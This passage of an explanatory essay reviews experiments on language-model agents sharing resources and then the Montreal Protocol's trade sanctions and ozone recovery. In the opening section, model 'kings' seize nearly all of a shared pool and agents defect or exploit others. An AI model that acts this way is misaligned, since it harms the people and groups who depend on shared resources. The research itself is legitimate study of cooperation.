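Even a selfish king earns more by holding back. If all four agents take $15 from a full pool, the remaining $60 doubles, and the king earns 20 a round, or 240 over the whole game. If the others take $15 each and the king takes the remaining $75 in the first round, it earns 25 and the game ends. Yet GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what the others left, and their pools lasted only one round. GPT-4o's king showed restraint in a run that Borah traces round by round, taking little until the last round, when it had no future harvests to protect.

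The results are a warning for any plan that relies on a strong central power, including a government able to tax every galaxy owner. A ruler who can protect a shared resource may also be able to destroy it, and may do so even when restraint would yield more.

### Agents that write their own laws

In the fishery where each agent needed 7 tons a round to survive, Rehm also let the agents pass laws they couldn't ignore. After each harvest, the agents discussed what to do and could propose laws, written as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between the agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. A checker ran each program on a copy of the game, sent faulty ones back for repair, and showed the voters a preview of the effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically every round.

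Rehm compared groups with and without laws in three lakes, with 40 runs for each lake and set of rules. The table shows how often a group lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving. A group that deliberately removed a member could still count as a success.

| Lake | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35 tons) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
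| Shrinks to 65 tons | 32.5 tons | 5% | 5% |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement could be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Laws made almost no difference in the lake that shrinks to 56 tons. That lake can feed only four agents, so the group has to remove someone, draw on savings or let someone starve.

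The agents often proposed removing members but almost never agreed to it. Across all three lakes, they passed 35% of proposed catch limits and 23% of welfare laws, but only 1.6% of laws whose preview named someone to be removed. The agents facing removal rarely voted for these laws, and most of the other agents voted against them too.

Rehm treats these votes as the main reason groups failed, but many of the rejected laws were bad. While the smallest lake was full, removing one agent would have been enough, yet 91 of the 118 laws that named victims there would have removed at least two. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That was the only successful run with laws in the smallest lake, so a run could count as a success even if a law removed most of its agents.

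Support for a removal depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. Rehm varied when one law would take effect. When the law would remove an agent at once, the preview named that agent, and 8% of votes were in favour. When it would remove someone only in a later crisis, the preview named nobody, and 55% were in favour. Most voters understood what they were approving, since two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when explaining their votes. Agents seem more willing to accept a rule that might affect any of them than one that targets a known agent.

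A single sentence in the prompt could matter even more. In the smallest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time without such a sentence. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and an instruction to pursue their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. These votes are therefore poor evidence of whether the agents have any settled willingness to make sacrifices.

Letting the models reason for longer raised the success rate in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. It led them to propose and pass more removals, and all 11 successful groups removed at least one member. Starting the group with 100 tons' worth of savings in the treasury raised success to the same rate, but 10 of those 11 successful groups kept all five agents. The savings could have covered a shortfall of 7 tons a round for the whole game, so the other 29 groups failed even though they had enough to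 save everyone.

Rehm also let one agent pass laws without a vote. Every proposed removal then became law, but only 15% of groups succeeded, so the vote can't have been the only obstacle. These dictators passed about three laws per run, while the groups that reasoned for longer passed more than ten. A dictator that reasoned for longer might have done better.

### When more reasoning helps

Longer reasoning helped Rehm's agents, whereas several reasoning models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game contributed little. Rehm notes that the improvement also conflicts with *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues test several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. Rehm cites it among the studies that found less cooperation from more capable models or stronger reasoning.

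The results may differ because correct reasoning leads to different conclusions in the two games. In the game with the common pot, an agent that calculates correctly finds that it earns the most by contributing nothing, unless someone punishes it for doing so. In the shrinking lake, it finds that some agents will starve unless the group acts early. If this is right, more capable models will depend less on reminders to cooperate and more on rules that make cooperation serve their interests.

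### Agents built to defect

A remedy that works among copies of one model may fail when a single agent sets out to exploit it. The election experiment comes closest to testing this, because two of its line-ups differ by only one candidate. With GPT-4o and instructions to be honest, 90% of runs lasted all six rounds when that candidate cared about the group, but 50% did when it was competitive. Voters could keep the competitive candidate out of office, but they couldn't stop it from fishing, and it took 11.5 tons a round. Groups with this candidate still lasted twice as long as groups with no leader. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, the competitive candidate did no clear harm.

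Ye and Steinhardt's agents faced many more defectors, since half the population misbehaved. Reputation with rising penalties still identified the bad agents better than chance in all 12 combinations. It is the only remedy here that researchers designed and tested against agents that would try to use it against others.

The symmetry methods have not been tested against a defector in the fishery. *Kant-Q* concedes that its agents would not notice or punish one. If one agent always took 40 tons, the others would never see a round in which everyone chose a smaller catch, so they would learn nothing about restraint.

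Punishment looks stronger in theory. If six agents contribute everything and a seventh contributes nothing, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by free riding, but it would lose 18 if each of the others spent one token punishing it. It could avoid this by joining the group without sanctions, but it would then lose its share of the six agents' pot. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't add such an agent, and GPT-4o's agents never punished anyone.

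Self-government has also not been tested with a planted defector, and Rehm leaves groups with conflicting ideals to later work. Such groups might find it easier to expel someone. When Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. The law they were voting on met none of these conditions, but a case against an agent that kept overfishing could meet them all.

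## How states saved the ozone layer

The language-model agents that could pay to punish one another seldom did. Governments had a similar problem in the 1980s, when many wanted the whole world to give up a group of chemicals that destroys the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to stop trading in these chemicals with any state that stayed outside the treaty, a penalty that cost them little. The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified the treaty in 1988, while still Cold War rivals, and every state has since joined.

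### Why no state could solve it alone

The ozone layer lies about 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies once used widely in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, drift up into the ozone layer and break it down.

A state that used CFCs got all the benefit of cheap refrigeration and bore only a small part of the harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described this as a tragedy of the commons. It also noted that the chemicals do the same damage wherever someone releases them. A state therefore couldn't protect the ozone layer over its own territory by cutting its own use.

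Nobody can force a state to sign a treaty, and a state that has signed can withdraw. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett concluded that such treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must do better as a member than outside, given what the others do.

### What was in the treaty

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states had ratified it, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. This meant early members wouldn't have to cut back while most of the world kept using the chemicals as before. The condition would have been very hard to meet without the United States.

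Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Without these rules, factories could have moved to a non-member and kept selling to their old customers. Economists call this leakage, and lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on Barrett's work present the trade ban as the negotiators' answer to it.

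Poorer states got an extra ten years to make the cuts. They had done little to cause the damage, and many were just starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. In 1990 the treaty's members also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer states pay poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that the fund pays for projects that UN agencies, the World Bank or individual governments carry out. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

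In 1987, members agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. A state that would have refused a complete ban could accept this first step. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. They could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty without every government having to ratify the change. Chemical companies could see that the market for CFCs was going to shrink, which gave them a reason to develop substitutes, and better substitutes made the next cut cheaper.

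### How staying out became a loss

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade rule changes a state's choice. Suppose there are 100 identical states. A state that gives up CFCs loses 3 but brings every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.1. If all of them give up CFCs, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. But as with the ten agents whose payments each added a little, a state does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Here it gains 3 − 0.1 = 2.9.

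Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and every trading partner that a state loses in this way costs it 0.05.

| Other states in the treaty | No trade rule: join / stay out | Trade rule: join / stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 / 0 | −7.85 / 0 |
| 50 | 2.1 / 5 | −0.35 / 2.5 |
| 80 | 5.1 / 8 | 4.15 / 4 |
| 99 | 7 / 9.9 | 7 / 4.95 |

With the trade rule, a state does better by joining once at least 79 others have joined. If fewer have, it does better by staying out, because joining would cut it off from most of its trading partners. Universal membership is now an equilibrium, and so is having no members. *Earth stewardship*, which draws on Barrett, describes this kind of change as turning a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem, and says the threat to restrict trade helped bring it about for ozone.

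Requiring a minimum number of members before a treaty takes effect helps states reach the better equilibrium. If the treaty in the example takes effect only with 80 members, a state risks nothing by signing early. Once 80 have signed, the remaining 20 want to join as well. The galaxy owners' 90% contract encouraged free riding because the signers had nothing to withhold from owners who refused. States outside the Montreal Protocol also benefited from the ozone layer that others protected, but members could withhold trade from them.

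The threat works only if states believe that members will carry it out. In the example, when the treaty has 80 members, the ban costs each of them 1 in lost trade, so they might prefer to drop it. The real ban cost much less than a general trade embargo would have, because it covered only a few chemicals and the products that contained them. Members also had a selfish reason to apply it, since it kept their industries from moving abroad.

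It is hard to tell how much the trade rule achieved alone, because a threat that works is seldom carried out. The fund and the falling price of substitutes also made joining more attractive over the same years. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credits credible sanctions, together with well-designed enforcement and a clear goal. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on equity, flexibility and accountability. The trade rule probably mattered most to states that cared little about ozone but needed to trade with members.

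### Paying states to join

For some states the trade penalty may not be enough to make them join. Suppose the last state outside the treaty in the example would have to pay 10 instead of 3 to give up CFCs. It would get 0 by joining and 4.95 by staying out, so it would not join. But its membership would be worth 0.15 to each of the other 99 states, 0.1 from the ozone and 0.05 from restored trade, or 14.85 altogether. They could pay it 5 to join and still be 9.85 better off in total.

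The trade rule keeps states in the treaty, but donors can still free ride on one another when they pay into the fund. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. For 2027–2029, the treaty's own technical panel estimated that poorer states would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, between 41% and 57% of that. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Pressure on national budgets may explain the shortfall just as well as free riding does.

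### What has happened to the ozone layer

Scientists working for the UN and the World Meteorological Organization assess the ozone layer every four years. Their 2022 assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If policies stayed the same, the scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. The full report of their next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

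Recovery takes this long because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. Their level over the Antarctic, where a region of very thin ozone called the ozone hole forms each year, peaked around 2000. By 2025 it had fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

The hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) reports that in 2026 it averaged 25 million square kilometres over its worst five weeks, the seventh largest in 48 years of records. Scientists blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. Even so, they estimated that the hole would have been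 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the hole's full recovery in the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment did.

### The factories that broke the ban

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, by 2010. It lasts about 50 years in the air, which allows scientists to work out how much people are releasing even if nobody reports it. If B is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔB the change over a year and τ the average lifetime in years, emissions are roughly

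ΔB + B/τ.

The amount of a gas in the air can fall even while emissions of it rise. Suppose the air holds 5,000 units and a fiftieth of this, 100 units, breaks down in a year. If the total falls by 60, people must have released 40 units. If it falls by only 45, they must have released 55.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported this pattern in CFC-11, which was still declining, but too slowly. They concluded that emissions had been rising since 2012 and seemed to come from East Asia. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Air samples couldn't identify the emitters, but investigations by *The New York Times* and others pointed to small factories that used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, according to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is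 back on track, scientists say* (2023).

Emissions fell after 2018, which suggests that the Chinese government cracked down on the factories. Montzka and others had warned that the ozone layer might recover as much as ten years late if the emissions continued. The 2022 assessment put the likely delay at about one year. The delay could be a few years longer, because much of the CFC-11 is still inside the foam and will leak out slowly, and nobody knows how much there is.

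The ozone layer could withstand this violation because each ton of CFC-11 adds only a little damage, whereas some goods are lost if a single agent fails to contribute. The trade rule did not directly help stop the violation, because it applies to states outside the treaty and China was a member. The remedy depended on public evidence and on a government able to control its own factories. It came late because the increase went undiscovered for about six years.

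### Why ozone was an easier case

Governments had several advantages that they may lack on other problems. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* mentions reasonable substitutes for CFCs, strong scientific agreement and a danger, skin cancer, that was easy to explain. A few large companies also made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter, and it could expect to sell the substitutes too. Both facts made the ban easier to enforce and weakened opposition. Enforcement is much harder when violators are numerous and obscure, as the small foam factories in China were.

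The United States also had little reason to free ride. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, more than 60 times the cost. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values lives saved far in the future, but even if this one put the benefits ten times too high, acting alone would still have been worth the cost. Unlike the hundred states in the example, the real negotiators included a powerful state that wanted the cuts anyway and could press others to follow.

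This makes the ozone case weaker evidence that rivals can escape a true Prisoner's Dilemma. The treaty was still needed, because the United States would gain more than twice as much if the others joined, and many of them did have a reason to free ride.

Scientists could also measure the gas from far away, without any factory's consent. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air, which is one difficulty for the 2026 proposals to slow AI development. Even for ozone, this advantage isn't guaranteed, because monitoring is itself a public good and states can free ride on it. KT Press reports a gap between countries' declared emissions of HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas that the treaty now covers, and what the atmosphere contains. In November 2025, members adopted a decision on improving regional monitoring, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). But the WMO warned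 the next year that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports.

The largest remaining problem may be that the treaty still lets companies use ozone-destroying substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that feedstock use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. Together these figures imply emissions about 19 times as high as if use had stayed level and only 0.5% had escaped. At current rates, these emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, much longer than the illegal CFC-11 probably will. Members discussed feedstocks at their 2025 meeting but couldn't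 agree on what to do.

Climate change is much harder to address with trade restrictions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that tighter limits would achieve little unless a treaty also made states join and comply. Trade penalties might do this, but he doubted that states would see strong ones as credible or legitimate. Almost every product is made using fossil fuels, so a ban as thorough as the one on CFCs would disrupt most world trade and hurt the states that imposed it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that Barrett finds the Paris Agreement of 2015 no better at assuring countries that others will do their part. He suggested separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 does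 this for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and don't harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. It extends the Montreal Protocol to HFCs and aims to cut their use by 80% by 2047, which could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, though its ban on trade with non-members doesn't start until 2033. That month, the UN climate summit in Turkey ended without an overall political deal because countries couldn't agree on fossil fuels, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.
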